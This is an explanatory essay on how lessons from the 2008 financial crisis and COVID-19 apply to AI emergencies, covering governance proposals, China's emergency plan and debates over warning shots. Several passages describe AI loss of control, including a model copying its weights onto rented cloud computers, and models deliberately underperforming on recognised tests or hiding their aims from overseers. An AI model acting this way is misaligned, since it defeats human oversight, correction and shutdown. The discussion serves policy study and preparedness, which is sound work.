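# Where comparisons with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 fail for AI emergencies

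## The 2008 crisis, COVID-19 and what an AI emergency would be

An AI emergency is a situation in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system's abilities, behaviour or misuse require action within hours to weeks to prevent severe harm. No government has yet had to manage one on the scale of a banking collapse or a pandemic, so planners look to past disasters. Two that come up repeatedly are the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), written for the London policy institute Chatham House, draws on both, along with the 2017 WannaCry computer attack, for lessons on how states and companies should prepare. Whether these comparisons are sound depends on how each crisis worked and what an AI emergency would have in common with it.

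### How the 2008 crisis worked

A bank borrows for short periods and lends for long ones. Its depositors can ask for their money tomorrow, while its mortgages pay back over decades. The arrangement holds as long as the depositors do not all ask at once. If they do, even a sound bank fails, because it cannot turn thirty-year loans into cash overnight at a fair price. Each depositor therefore has a reason to leave as soon as the others look likely to leave, and the fear of a failure can produce the failure. Bernanke (2012), in *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response*, describes 2008 as a classic panic of this kind, and adds that joining a run can be perfectly rational for each person in it. (Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, throughout the crisis, so he was also describing his own work.)

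Deposit insurance had mostly ended bank runs by ordinary savers. But by the 2000s much lending had moved to what economists call shadow banks: investment banks, money market funds (which hold short-term debt and which investors treat as cash) and other firms that did the work of banks without the same safety net. Many of them relied on very short-term loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, found that some firms had to renew tens of billions of dollars of borrowing every night.

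Then US house prices fell and homeowners began to default, above all on subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit. The losses came to hundreds of billions of dollars. As Bernanke points out, the collapse of internet shares a few years earlier had destroyed more than $8 trillion of paper wealth but led to only a short, mild recession. Many kinds of investors had shared those losses. The mortgage losses did more damage because they fell on heavily indebted firms at the centre of the financial system, and outsiders could not tell which firms had how much.

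The damage spread largely through the repo market, where a firm borrows cash against securities that it hands over as collateral. The lender provides slightly less than the securities are worth, a gap called a haircut. In a hypothetical case, a firm holds $100 of mortgage securities at a 2 per cent haircut, so it has borrowed $98 and put in $2 of its own. If nervous lenders raise the haircut to 10 per cent, the firm's $2 will support only $20 of securities, and it must either find another $8 or sell $80 of what it holds. Other firms in the same position are selling the same securities, so prices drop, the collateral loses value, and lenders raise the haircut again or refuse to lend at all. This contagion made the crisis much larger than its original cause, because forced sales cut the price of other assets too and caused losses even at firms that had never bought a bad mortgage.

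The financial crisis peaked in September 2008 with the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. A money market fund that had lent to Lehman announced that its shares, which investors had thought of as cash, were worth less than a dollar each. Investors withdrew roughly $300 billion from similar funds within a week, according to *Temporary Guarantee Program for Money Market Funds* (McNamara, 2016).

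The authorities began with emergency lending, which gives a sound firm cash so it doesn't have to sell assets in a falling market. In the six weeks after Lehman's failure, the Federal Reserve's balance sheet doubled to about $2 trillion, according to a history of the period by the FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits. But a loan does little for a firm whose losses have wiped out its capital, or for one that everybody believes is in that position. So governments also gave guarantees, promising to cover other people's debts. The US Treasury alone guaranteed more than $3.5 trillion in money market funds. Governments also put new capital into firms, including about $245 billion into American financial institutions. In the spring of 2009, US regulators publicly tested whether the 19 largest bank holding companies could survive a deeper slump, and over the following months the tested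 banks raised $120 billion from private investors.

By then the panic had done much of its harm to the wider economy. The FDIC puts American job losses at 8.8 million, half of them in the six months after the worst of the panic, and cites estimates of $10 trillion to $14 trillion for the total cost to the US economy.

### How COVID-19 worked

An epidemic grows by multiplication. Each infected person infects a few others, who do the same, and the number of cases doubles at a steady interval until something interrupts it. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that interval for Europe in early 2020, before governments imposed strong restrictions. Confirmed cases doubled about every three days, with national figures between 2.2 and 4.3. If N₀ is the number of cases at the start, the number after t days is

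N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/3)

which means eight times as many cases after nine days and about a thousand times as many after thirty. Most of the early published research had put the doubling time at five to seven days. A planner who took six days from that literature would have expected cases to grow 32-fold in a month, an error of a factor of 32.

Delay made this worse because the figures available to officials were out of date. An infected person typically took about five days to feel ill, and a British patient who needed hospital care took about five more to get there. By mid-March Britain was testing people with symptoms only if they reached hospital, so its case count reflected infections from nine or ten days earlier. Any new rule took at least as long to show a result. On 13 March 2020 the British government told people with symptoms to isolate at home, and Pellis and colleagues found that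 confirmed cases kept growing at the same rate for another nine days, increasing roughly eightfold.

Deaths lag further behind. In round numbers again, suppose one infected person in a hundred dies, three weeks after catching the virus. The first death then implies about a hundred infections three weeks earlier. If infections double every three days, they have doubled seven times since, so the country has about 12,800 infections on the day of its first death. Governments that waited for visible harm before acting let infections keep growing at this rate. *The scale and dynamics of COVID-19 epidemics across Europe* estimates that a typical European epidemic grew more than tenfold in the time it took to impose a lockdown.

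Lockdowns and other distancing rules shrank the epidemic by cutting contacts until each infected person passed the virus to fewer than one other on average. They left nearly everyone as vulnerable as before. Blood surveys after Europe's first wave generally found antibodies in less than a tenth of a country's population, so growth could start again once people resumed their contacts. Distancing therefore delayed infections, and its value depended on what became available during the delay.

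Vaccines left far fewer people at risk of dying from COVID-19. Regulators authorised the first of them within twelve months of the virus being identified, whereas the usual process takes a decade or more. Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026), in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, put the cost of developing and delivering the vaccines at $79.4 billion and cite a modelling study in which they prevented 14 to 20 million deaths in their first year of use, or about $4,000 to $5,700 per death prevented. The model compares history with a world in which nobody was vaccinated and everything else, including restrictions and personal caution, stayed the same. That is a strong assumption, because people with no vaccine to wait for might have kept their distance for longer or given up sooner.

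The official COVID-19 death toll exceeds 7 million. Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of 19.2 million to 36.3 million excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal years.

### Four types of AI emergency

AI emergencies would differ from one another at least as much as a bank run differs from an epidemic. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) usefully sorts the most severe possibilities into four classes.

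One is an AI-assisted cyberattack. A criminal gang might use an AI model to find unknown flaws in hospital software and lock a whole country's patient records in one night. Attacks have spread this quickly before. In 2017, WannaCry, which locked victims' files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. But WannaCry used a flaw that Microsoft had published a fix for two months earlier, while an attacker with a capable model could look for flaws that nobody has fixed.

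An AI-assisted biological attack would be slower and probably deadlier. A small group might use a model to help them design and release a pathogen that fills hospitals on every continent.

Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably correct, contain or shut down an AI system, is the type of AI emergency with the least precedent. In an example from Mengesha and colleagues, an unreleased model copies its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, onto rented cloud computers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so switching off the original machine would no longer be enough to stop it.

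The last type is the seizure of power with AI. Wilkinson and colleagues imagine plotters toppling a government by combining automated propaganda, faked appearances by national leaders and cyberattacks on state systems. Mengesha and colleagues use a broader category, power concentration, which also covers people entitled to use the AI system.

The limit of hours to weeks excludes slower harms from the definition. Mass unemployment caused by AI might do more damage than many cyberattacks, but a government would have months or years to debate it, and the lessons of emergency response would be of little use. The four types also omit a scenario that does belong among emergencies, which Wilkinson and colleagues describe, in which the major AI providers fail simultaneously and bring down the banks, hospitals and food distributors that rely on them. This scenario involves no attack and no escaped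 AI system. It is also the AI emergency that most resembles 2008, because everybody else is exposed to a handful of central firms.

The biological type is similarly close to COVID-19, so the comparison is hardly an analogy. A pathogen designed with a model's help would still spread by doubling and go unseen for days, so what epidemiologists learned in 2020 would apply directly. Neither crisis involved anything as close to loss of control or the seizure of power, so what we can learn from them about those types depends almost entirely on whether the comparison is a good one.

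### When a lesson transfers

To argue from analogy is to infer that what held in one case will hold in another because the two are alike in some ways. Counting the similarities is a poor way to judge such an argument. The WannaCry ransomware spread from machine to machine much as a virus spreads from person to person, and a security researcher stopped it on the evening of the first day by buying an internet domain name. Nobody could have stopped COVID-19 that way, however similar the two kinds of spread were.

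A better test is to ask why the lesson worked. Every lesson from a past crisis rests on a claim, stated or not, that a measure helped because of some feature of the situation. The lesson transfers only if the new case shares that feature. A difference between the cases is relevant if it removes the reason the lesson worked, so the same difference can be relevant to one lesson and irrelevant to another.

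*Parallels Between Financial Regulation Prior to the Global Financial Crisis* (Longworth and Milne, 2021) is a useful test case because it compares the two older crises with each other. It lists ten parallels between the poor preparation for 2008 and the poor preparation for COVID-19. One is that banks held too little capital and health authorities held too few masks and ventilators. Both kinds of reserve have to be built up in advance because they are hard to get once a crisis has begun. Investors will not put money into banks during a panic, and countries that make masks keep them during a pandemic. Masks and capital otherwise have almost nothing in common. Masks expire, for example, but this means only that somebody has to rotate the stock, and it does not weaken the case for having one.

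In 2008, unlike in most AI emergencies, fear itself did a large part of the damage, so government guarantees could limit it at little cost. The Treasury guaranteed money market funds for a year, paid out nothing and collected about $1.2 billion in fees, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Expiration of Guarantee Program for Money Market Funds* (2009). On the usual account, the promise removed the reason to withdraw, so nobody needed the money. A guarantee would not work the same way against an AI model that had copied itself onto rented computers. A government could promise to compensate every victim, but the copies would keep running because a loss of confidence didn't start them.

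Another lesson from 2008 still applies. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that officials had no comprehensive plan for containing the crisis, and that they added to the panic by rescuing one large firm, letting the next fail and then rescuing a third. Mixed signals matter somewhat less where fear is not the problem, but governments need a plan either way. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis in advance. In the case of the escaped model, somebody has to order the cloud companies to shut the machines down, and the model can go on copying itself while officials argue about who may give the order.

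The 2008 lesson about guarantees could still apply to part of an AI emergency. If a cyberattack on a large bank frightened its depositors into a run, for example, fear would again be causing the damage.

These lessons assume that we know why a measure worked, which is still disputed for 2008. The Cato Institute's *Why Shadow Banking Didn't Cause the Financial Crisis* (2022) disagrees with much of Bernanke's account. It questions whether indiscriminate panic spread the run from one money market fund to the others and whether federal intervention ended the crisis, and it argues that investors mostly made targeted moves, often for regulatory or legal reasons. Neither side is disinterested, since Cato is a libertarian institute that generally opposes regulation and Bernanke was defending his own decisions. The withdrawal of $300 billion in a week, with runs in several other markets around the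 same time, seems to fit a panic better than a series of targeted moves. But the fact that nobody claimed on the guarantee is weaker evidence that it worked than it looks, because there would also have been no claims if investors had calmed down on their own. If Cato is right, the lesson about guarantees might fail even in the next banking crisis, let alone in an AI emergency. The case for deciding beforehand who is in charge would still hold, because it doesn't depend on how the panic spread.

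## The case for learning from the two crises

Planners who draw on 2008 and COVID-19 are mostly making a claim about governments, and they seldom think that an AI model is much like a bank or a virus. Before both crises, officials overlooked warnings, kept too little in reserve and left it unclear who would decide what. The same kinds of institutions, under the same pressures, would have to manage an AI emergency, so they could easily fail in the same ways. If that is right, the two crises are worth studying even if the next hazard has little in common with either.

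### The same failures twice

The best evidence for this comes from Longworth and Milne, whose ten parallels cover much more than low stocks of capital and masks, and several concern warnings. By the early 2000s economists had good evidence that rapid credit growth combined with rising asset prices made a financial crisis more likely. The Federal Reserve knew that riskier kinds of mortgage were spreading but played down the danger because banks seemed to have plenty of capital and little direct exposure. It paid too little attention to indirect exposure, especially among investment banks that it did not supervise. Canada had a group that scanned the world for early signs of outbreaks, but the government effectively dismantled it in May 2019, a few months before the first cases of COVID-19.

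Officials also lacked timely figures in both crises. Some banks in 2008 took up to a week to work out how much ready cash they had. In early 2020 health authorities often could not add up one day's test results by the next morning, and Canadian provinces recorded their data in ways that were hard to compare. Banks and health authorities had also not rehearsed for a severe enough crisis. The stress tests that banks ran before 2008 assumed much milder market trouble than what followed, and Longworth and Milne found little sign that health authorities had practised for a pandemic like the influenza of 1918. Both crises did some of their worst damage where supervision was weak. Investment banks answered to a securities regulator with little expertise in credit risk, while care workers moved between poorly supervised nursing homes and could carry the virus with them.

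None of these failures was specific to mortgages or viruses, so a government could ask the same questions about AI today. Is anyone responsible for watching for early signs? Could that person get data within a day from a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models)? Have officials rehearsed an incident worse than any so far? Which companies have no regulator supervising them?

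Hindsight makes this sort of evidence look stronger than it is. After any disaster somebody can find a warning that officials ignored, and Longworth and Milne do not count the warnings that came to nothing. A comparison within one country is harder to dismiss. Most Australian states put arriving travellers into quarantine hotels under military supervision, but Victoria hired a private contractor, and its quarantine broke down. By the end of 2020 its capital, Melbourne, accounted for about 90 per cent of Australia's roughly 900 COVID-19 deaths. New South Wales, with a similar population, had a small fraction of Victoria's death rate. Luck probably played a part, since a single escaped infection can grow into a large outbreak anywhere. But Victoria also had weak testing and contact tracing, which a state can fix in advance.

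The bank reforms that followed 2008 are also encouraging. Regulators spent about ten years making banks hold more capital and pass harder tests, and Longworth and Milne judge that the banks were in relatively good shape when COVID-19 arrived. So a reform prompted by a mortgage crisis helped in a pandemic, because capital absorbs losses whatever causes them. Governments also spent enormous sums in 2020 to keep the banks' borrowers solvent, so the pandemic was not a clean test of the reform.

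### Why 2008 led to lasting rules

Wilkinson and colleagues ask the narrower question of which crises lead governments to agree on lasting international rules. They used desk research and 2025 interviews with crisis experts to compare the 2008 crisis, COVID-19 and WannaCry. They chose these three partly because the responses were so different. Central banks and finance ministries took charge in 2008, an informal network of experts dealt with WannaCry, and governments improvised during COVID-19.

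By Wilkinson and colleagues' standard, the 2008 crisis was a success despite the damage it did, because it led to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, and Basel III, a set of international rules on bank capital. They attribute that success to four conditions that held in 2008 but, in their view, not in the pandemic.

| Condition | 2008 | COVID-19 |
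|---|---|---|
| Harm shared by all major powers | Banks failed and credit froze in all major economies at once | Governments blamed one another and competed for vaccines, despite a shared interest in controlling the virus |
| Existing institutions | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies were already in place | The World Health Organization was already weak and had no means of enforcement |
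| Agreed understanding of causes | Officials understood how financial contagion spreads | People disputed the virus's origin, and expertise became a political issue |
| Concentrated authority | Emergency powers let a few officials act fast | Countries went their own ways, from voluntary measures in Sweden to "zero-COVID" in China |

If they are right, an AI failure that froze payments in America, China and Europe on the same day would be more likely to produce an agreement than an accident in one country's laboratory, where each side could blame the other. Governments can't choose which emergency they face, so Wilkinson and colleagues concentrate on what governments can prepare. Their proposal would give AI security institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, a formal role in emergencies. Governments would also write emergency powers that start automatically on a trigger, an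 observation agreed in advance that sets off a defined action. These powers might include demanding data from a company or temporarily restricting its operations, and courts could review their use.

They also want draft treaties written in advance. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration, is a precedent. The American-led draft was ready years before it was politically possible to adopt it. Wilkinson and colleagues call their whole approach second-best. They would rather have rules before a crisis, but think that rivalry between the United States and China makes this close to impossible.

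The study's three hand-picked cases cannot establish which of the four conditions mattered, because four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways. All four held in 2008 and all four failed in the pandemic, so any one of them could explain the difference, and so could some other factor. For example, reckless lending is human conduct that a rule can forbid, but no rule can forbid a virus from spreading. If that was the real reason, it would be good news for AI, where much of the danger also comes from what companies and users choose to do.

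The picture of 2008 is also too simple. Canada's large banks survived, as Longworth and Milne point out, so the harm was uneven. The Federal Reserve seemed unaware of the danger to the whole system for the first year of the crisis, which suggests that the causes were not clearly understood. No single American institution was responsible for the stability of the whole financial system.

Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster as a successful case because it led to binding conventions on nuclear safety. But the harm fell mainly on the Soviet Union and its neighbours, and everybody knew which government to blame. Countries therefore probably don't need to suffer equal harm to reach binding agreements.

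The best-supported condition is that institutions existed before the crisis. This fits 2008, the pandemic and also Chernobyl, where the International Atomic Energy Agency gave negotiators somewhere to meet. Even with such institutions, the main financial reforms took about ten years to adopt. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a similar delay would leave governments regulating systems that are no longer in use. That seems a good reason to have the draft treaty ready before a crisis.

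Handling an emergency well is also different from producing a lasting treaty. A government could contain an escaped AI model within a day and create no new rules, or handle the escape terribly and sign a convention the following year. The four conditions mostly concern lasting treaties. The study's advice to decide in advance who may act and what will trigger action is more useful for handling the emergency itself.

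### An office for AI emergencies

Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, makes a more specific proposal in *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* (Georgetown Security Studies Review, 2024). At the time, a presidential order, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, required federal agencies to develop tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. Wasil noticed that nobody had settled what should happen if a test found one. If the Department of Energy learned that a new model could help someone develop a weapon of mass destruction, officials would have to invent a response in a hurry. It was also unclear which agency, if any, was responsible for loss of control.

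His model for filling this gap is the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created after COVID-19. The office is responsible for biological threats as a whole, including those that no other agency handles. It clarifies which agency does what, advises on cooperation with other countries and runs drills. It is also part of the Executive Office of the President, so warnings do not have to go through a department first.

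Wasil suggests two AI drills. In one, a whistleblower reveals a technique that lets a publicly available model develop a new biological weapon, and the government has a short time to act before the technique becomes widely known. In the other, an AI system begins to automate AI research, and far more powerful systems suddenly appear without adequate safeguards. The first drill has a clear deadline and a familiar kind of harm, while in the second, officials would have to decide whether they were in an emergency.

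Wasil concedes several differences between pandemics and AI emergencies. Scientists understand pathogens much better than they understand AI models, and many of the AI systems that worried him in 2024 did not yet exist. Dangerous biological research is regulated and takes place in approved facilities, while the most powerful AI comes from technology companies that tend to move fast. Every pandemic involves a biological agent, whereas an AI emergency could begin with a terrorist, a foreign government or the AI system itself.

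The last of these differences, the greater variety of threats, arguably strengthens the case for an office. Somebody has to sort out responsibilities quickly when many agencies have a claim on the problem, and more varied threats involve more agencies. Poor understanding of AI is a bigger problem for the drills, because officials can rehearse only emergencies they can describe. The lack of regulation also limits the office, which might establish within an hour which agency should act and then find that the agency has no power to make a company hand over its test results.

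### Why China's emergency plan lists AI

China has already started to fit AI into the system it uses for other emergencies. In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new national emergency plan. Xinhua, the state news agency, released its main contents as *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》* (2025). The plan's long list of things for officials to monitor for early signs of trouble includes earthquakes, infectious diseases, unusual movements in finance and "AI security" (the Chinese word, *anquan*, means both safety and security).

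*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) says this indicates that the authorities are seriously considering an AI catastrophe on the scale of a natural disaster. The list alone is weak evidence of that, because it also includes traffic conditions and plant pests. Another part of the plan classifies emergencies as natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents or threats to public security. It lists cybersecurity and data-security incidents under accidents but does not mention AI. So the plan treats AI as a possible cause of emergencies but does not give AI emergencies their own category.

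The plan gives no reason for including AI. It probably does so because China's emergency system has always covered many hazards, so adding another takes little extra work. According to *《应急预案数字化指南》解读*, an explanatory note on digital emergency plans from the city of Shenzhen, the country built up its system of plans after the SARS epidemic of 2003. *《突发事件应急预案管理办法》修订说明*, a note from China's Ministry of Emergency Management on revising the rules for such plans, mentions lessons from both COVID-19 and the 2021 floods in Zhengzhou. Chinese law divides the handling of any emergency into the same four phases: preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. An official can add AI to the monitoring phase without a theory of how it resembles other hazards.

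The leadership was also moving in this direction. Three days after Xinhua released the plan, the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, held a study session on public safety. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* reports that the session grouped AI risks with disaster prevention, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. By September a national standards committee had issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a new standards roadmap shows growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Together, these are much better evidence of serious intent than one entry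 in a monitoring list.

Chinese agencies had a small test of the arrangement in early 2026. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can operate a user's computer and accounts, had spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor the agent and shut it down if it behaved abnormally. Zhang and colleagues describe the regulators' response as swift. But this was an easy case, because the agencies knew roughly what could go wrong and could tell state bodies to stop using the software. They would have no authority over a model that had copied itself onto foreign computers.

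### Emergencies that already have responders

Under the Chinese plan, the type of harm mostly determines who responds. The National Health Commission handles health emergencies, the Cyberspace Administration handles cybersecurity incidents, and the Ministry of Public Security coordinates the response to major threats to public security. None of them has to establish whether AI was involved before it responds.

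This suggests a way to prepare for AI emergencies without relying on analogy. Governments would encounter many of them as outbreaks, cyberattacks or bank runs, and they already employ people to deal with all three. Doctors isolate infectious patients whether the pathogen came from a bat or from a group that made it using an AI model. If a faked video of a bank's chief executive sets off a run, the central bank can lend to the bank just as it would after an ordinary rumour. In such cases, responders would be drawing on their own professional experience from 2020 or 2008. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly suggest that the Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks that AI causes.

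Existing responders also stay in practice. Hospitals face outbreaks and security teams face ransomware every year, so they have a reason to keep their staff, equipment and contact lists in order. A separate office for AI emergencies might wait years for its first emergency. Canada's outbreak-monitoring group had been useful before, but the government still wound it down during a quiet period.

This argument applies more to some types of emergency than others. In the pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues, existing institutions could partly absorb biological and cyber threats, but not loss of control or power concentration. An escaped model might go weeks without doing anything that a hospital, a central bank or a police force would recognise as its responsibility. People seizing power might control some of the responders.

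Even familiar emergencies could overwhelm a system that assigns them to agencies by type of harm. If attackers used AI to shut down a country's payment networks, the cybersecurity agency would see a software problem, the central bank would see frightened depositors and the police would see a crime. Each could do its job well without anyone noticing that the same model was helping the attackers find their next target. An office like the one Wasil proposes could help, because it would leave these agencies in place and give someone the job of combining their reports.

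Knowing the cause of the harm also matters more as the emergency goes on. A health ministry can contain an outbreak without knowing that an AI model helped create the pathogen. But without that knowledge, nobody will think to restrict the model, and another group may already be using it in the same way.

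## The case that the comparisons mislead

People who draw lessons from 2008 and COVID-19 assume that governments fail in much the same ways whatever the hazard. Sceptics think the differences between hazards matter more than these common failures. They think planners with a pandemic in mind will protect the wrong things, assume that AI has defences like those of public health, and wait for a warning that may never come.

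### Manheim's three differences

In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024), David Manheim finds the differences between the dangers of pathogens and those of AI more compelling than the similarities. Manheim, who works on both kinds of risk, groups the differences into three categories.

Manheim argues that pathogens attack bodies, which change little and have evolved defences that scientists increasingly understand. AI could harm people's bodies too, along with their computer systems, courts, politics and infrastructure, most of which were not designed to withstand such an attack. Readers objected that pathogens also infect crops, and that immunologists would hardly call the immune system well understood. Manheim replied that immunologists at least know how to get an answer, because they can test a vaccine in the laboratory and then in trials. Nobody, he argued, can verify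 that an AI model is safe without deploying it, and even deployment reveals little about how people might misuse it later.

He next compares ways to reduce the harm. A treaty bans biological weapons, laboratories have spent decades reducing accidents, and governments can redirect health spending to fight a pandemic. The effort to manage AI risks had, by his estimate, at most a few thousand people and a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and its methods were almost entirely theoretical.

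Manheim points out that health authorities have mandatory disease-reporting rules and well-known bodies to receive the reports. In AI, he wrote, it was unclear what anyone should report, no body existed to receive reports, and no rule required developers to follow safety standards.

Legislation has made part of this out of date. Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. In the United States, though, neither of the two federal agencies that Mehta considers for the job has a mandate to collect such reports. Manheim also wrote that many AI researchers actively opposed safeguards and called the dangers absurd, which looks dated too. The OECD's *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100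 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways of controlling the pace of AI development. But there is still no AI equivalent of the treaty on biological weapons.

These changes expose a weakness in the argument, because much of what Manheim says about defences and standards describes what people had built by 2024. If no organisation receives reports of AI incidents, that is a reason to set one up, perhaps modelled on those in public health, and doesn't show that such a model would fail.

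The differences that would remain even with better institutions are more serious. One is the variety of targets. A health ministry protects the human body, but no single ministry protects all of hospitals' software, elections and power grids. Another, which Manheim mentions only in passing, is self-interest. Researchers generally support laboratory safety rules because a worker who ignores them may be the first to fall ill, whereas an engineer who skips a safety test gets the model out sooner and is in no more danger than anyone else. If a government copied the fairly weak legal requirements on laboratories, it might find AI developers much less willing to comply.

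### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that Manheim's question had no answer because how alike two things are depends on the topic. Byrnes and Manheim, for example, are extremely similar in a conversation about anatomy but may have little in common in one about films. By the same reasoning, a difference between pandemics and AI can defeat a particular inference but cannot make the analogy bad in general.

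Byrnes worried that people would cite the post to dismiss sound arguments. For example, someone might warn that governments could be just as slow after an AI disaster, because they spent too little on preventing pandemics even after COVID-19. Pointing out that AI can attack more kinds of target than a virus can would not answer that warning.

Manheim accepted much of this and based his defence on how people use the comparison in practice. In the discussions he had seen, people either drew it carefully and discussed the differences, or drew it badly and misled their listeners. He did not object to saying that AI progress is exponential and that COVID-19 showed the need to intervene early, but he strongly opposed the claim that AI needs regulating the way pathogens do, because it leaves out all the specifics that would make it true or false.

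Byrnes's logic is right, and it amounts to asking whether a difference removes the reason a lesson worked. Manheim's claim about practice is empirical, and he supports it only with his own impressions. Some planners do better than he feared. Wasil, for instance, modelled an AI office on a pandemic office and listed the differences himself. But a minister who hears that AI is "like a pandemic" may well picture a visible outbreak, an experienced agency and a vaccine on the way, and an AI emergency might have none of these.

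### Criticism of the 2008 comparison

Most sceptical writing is about the comparison with pandemics. The most detailed criticism of the financial comparison comes from Mehta, who advocates it. He wants to adapt the Basel III rules on bank capital to the AI systems that developers use internally. A bank with riskier assets must hold more capital, and under his scheme a developer with a riskier system would have to test it more, accept more audits and isolate it more strictly.

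Mehta concedes that the analogy breaks in several places. A bank's capital is what remains after subtracting its debts from its assets. If it has $100 billion of assets and $92 billion of debts, its capital is $8 billion, and an auditor can check both figures. Nobody can audit the danger of an AI system like this. Mehta's main measure multiplies three estimates:

risk score = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the system, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1. Suppose C is 100 units and R is 0.5. An evaluator who puts autonomy at 0.8 gets a score of 40, while one who puts it at 0.4 gets 20. The lower score would mean lighter precautions, and nobody could settle which evaluator was right by checking a set of accounts.

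Banks also face lenders and investors who constantly reassess them. In 2008, rising haircuts (larger discounts on collateral) showed that lenders were losing trust, but no market continuously reprices the risk that a developer's AI systems pose. Credit booms build over years, while AI capabilities advance in cycles of weeks to quarters. Supervisors therefore have less time to judge what they are seeing, and no central bank can step in if the precautions fail.

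Mehta then says a hostile reviewer might object that his scheme could import the ratios and tiers of bank regulation without the conditions that make them work, and so provide false assurance. He answers that he is borrowing the function of the bank rules, not their form, and that pilot exercises would test the measures first. Testing the measures first is sensible, but officials may still trust the resulting number too much. The Federal Reserve was falsely reassured by banks' apparently ample capital before 2008, and a score based on guesses about autonomy could mislead officials more easily than a ratio based on audited accounts.

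Lessons from 2008 have limits even within finance. According to *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), every crisis is unique in its details, because the authorities would have prevented any crisis they saw coming. People realised only afterwards that the key channel in 2008 was the packaging of subprime mortgages into complex securities, with banks keeping the parts whose risk they modelled poorly. A regulator who closes that channel makes a repeat of 2008 less likely, but the next crisis will probably come through another one. This is a good argument against planning for AI emergencies around one detailed scenario, but a weaker one against general reserves, such as the bank capital that helped in 2020.

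### The argument that no useful warning will come

Governments and investigators survived the financial crisis and the pandemic and could learn from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the worst AI emergency would leave nobody to learn from it. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligent AI system, one that surpasses every human at almost every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with anything like current methods. In an online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they ask whether a smaller disaster might first alarm the world enough to act.

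Their pessimism rests on two premises. The first is that a superintelligent system would give no survivable warning, because a system able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that let somebody shut it down. The second is that any disaster people did survive would come from a much weaker system, and they would probably learn the wrong lesson from it or none. If both are true, the comparisons with 2008 and COVID-19 are dangerous, because they encourage governments to expect a first crisis that prepares them for the next. Testing the first premise requires evidence about how AI systems would behave, while the second requires evidence about how people would react.

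### Whether weaker systems would reveal the danger

A system certain of winning would have little reason to show its intentions early. Some evidence suggests that today's models can hide things. Mehta cites research in which frontier models deliberately did worse on tests they recognised as tests. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* that a model aware of being tested may stop misbehaving where its overseers can see, even if the underlying tendency remains.

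The best objection is that weaker systems would show the same faults first. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Boaz Barak (2025) argues that AI abilities grow continuously, so people should see larger and larger failures long before one that could kill everybody. (Barak is a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, so he has a professional stake in the idea that such work can succeed.) A takeover would come as a surprise only if generation after generation of models hid their aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which he considers possible but highly unlikely.

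Researchers can deliberately train a model to misbehave and check which methods detect or correct the fault, rather than wait for these failures to happen by accident. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls such models "a testing ground for iteration". The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* adds that researchers have already learned a good deal from existing models' attempts to deceive people.

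Yudkowsky replies to Barak that gradual progress does not help, because at some point researchers move from failures they can study to one that "kills the observer". Methods that worked before that point must then work after it without a trial. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect such a sharp divide. Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), thinks their argument secretly depends on a sudden leap in ability; Yudkowsky denies that it does. Rob Bensinger, in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), defends a milder version of the claim, in which work on today's models is insufficient but not irrelevant. The philosopher William MacAskill asked in response how anyone could be so confident that it is insufficient.

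A commenter on Barak's review stated the disagreement more precisely, using two levels of ability: X, at which AI systems can reliably hide their aims, and Y, at which they could take over. If X is far below Y, researchers can catch and study dishonest systems only up to X, and their methods must then work untested on systems between X and Y. If the two levels are close together, or Y comes first, dishonest systems will keep revealing their aims until they are close to being able to take over.

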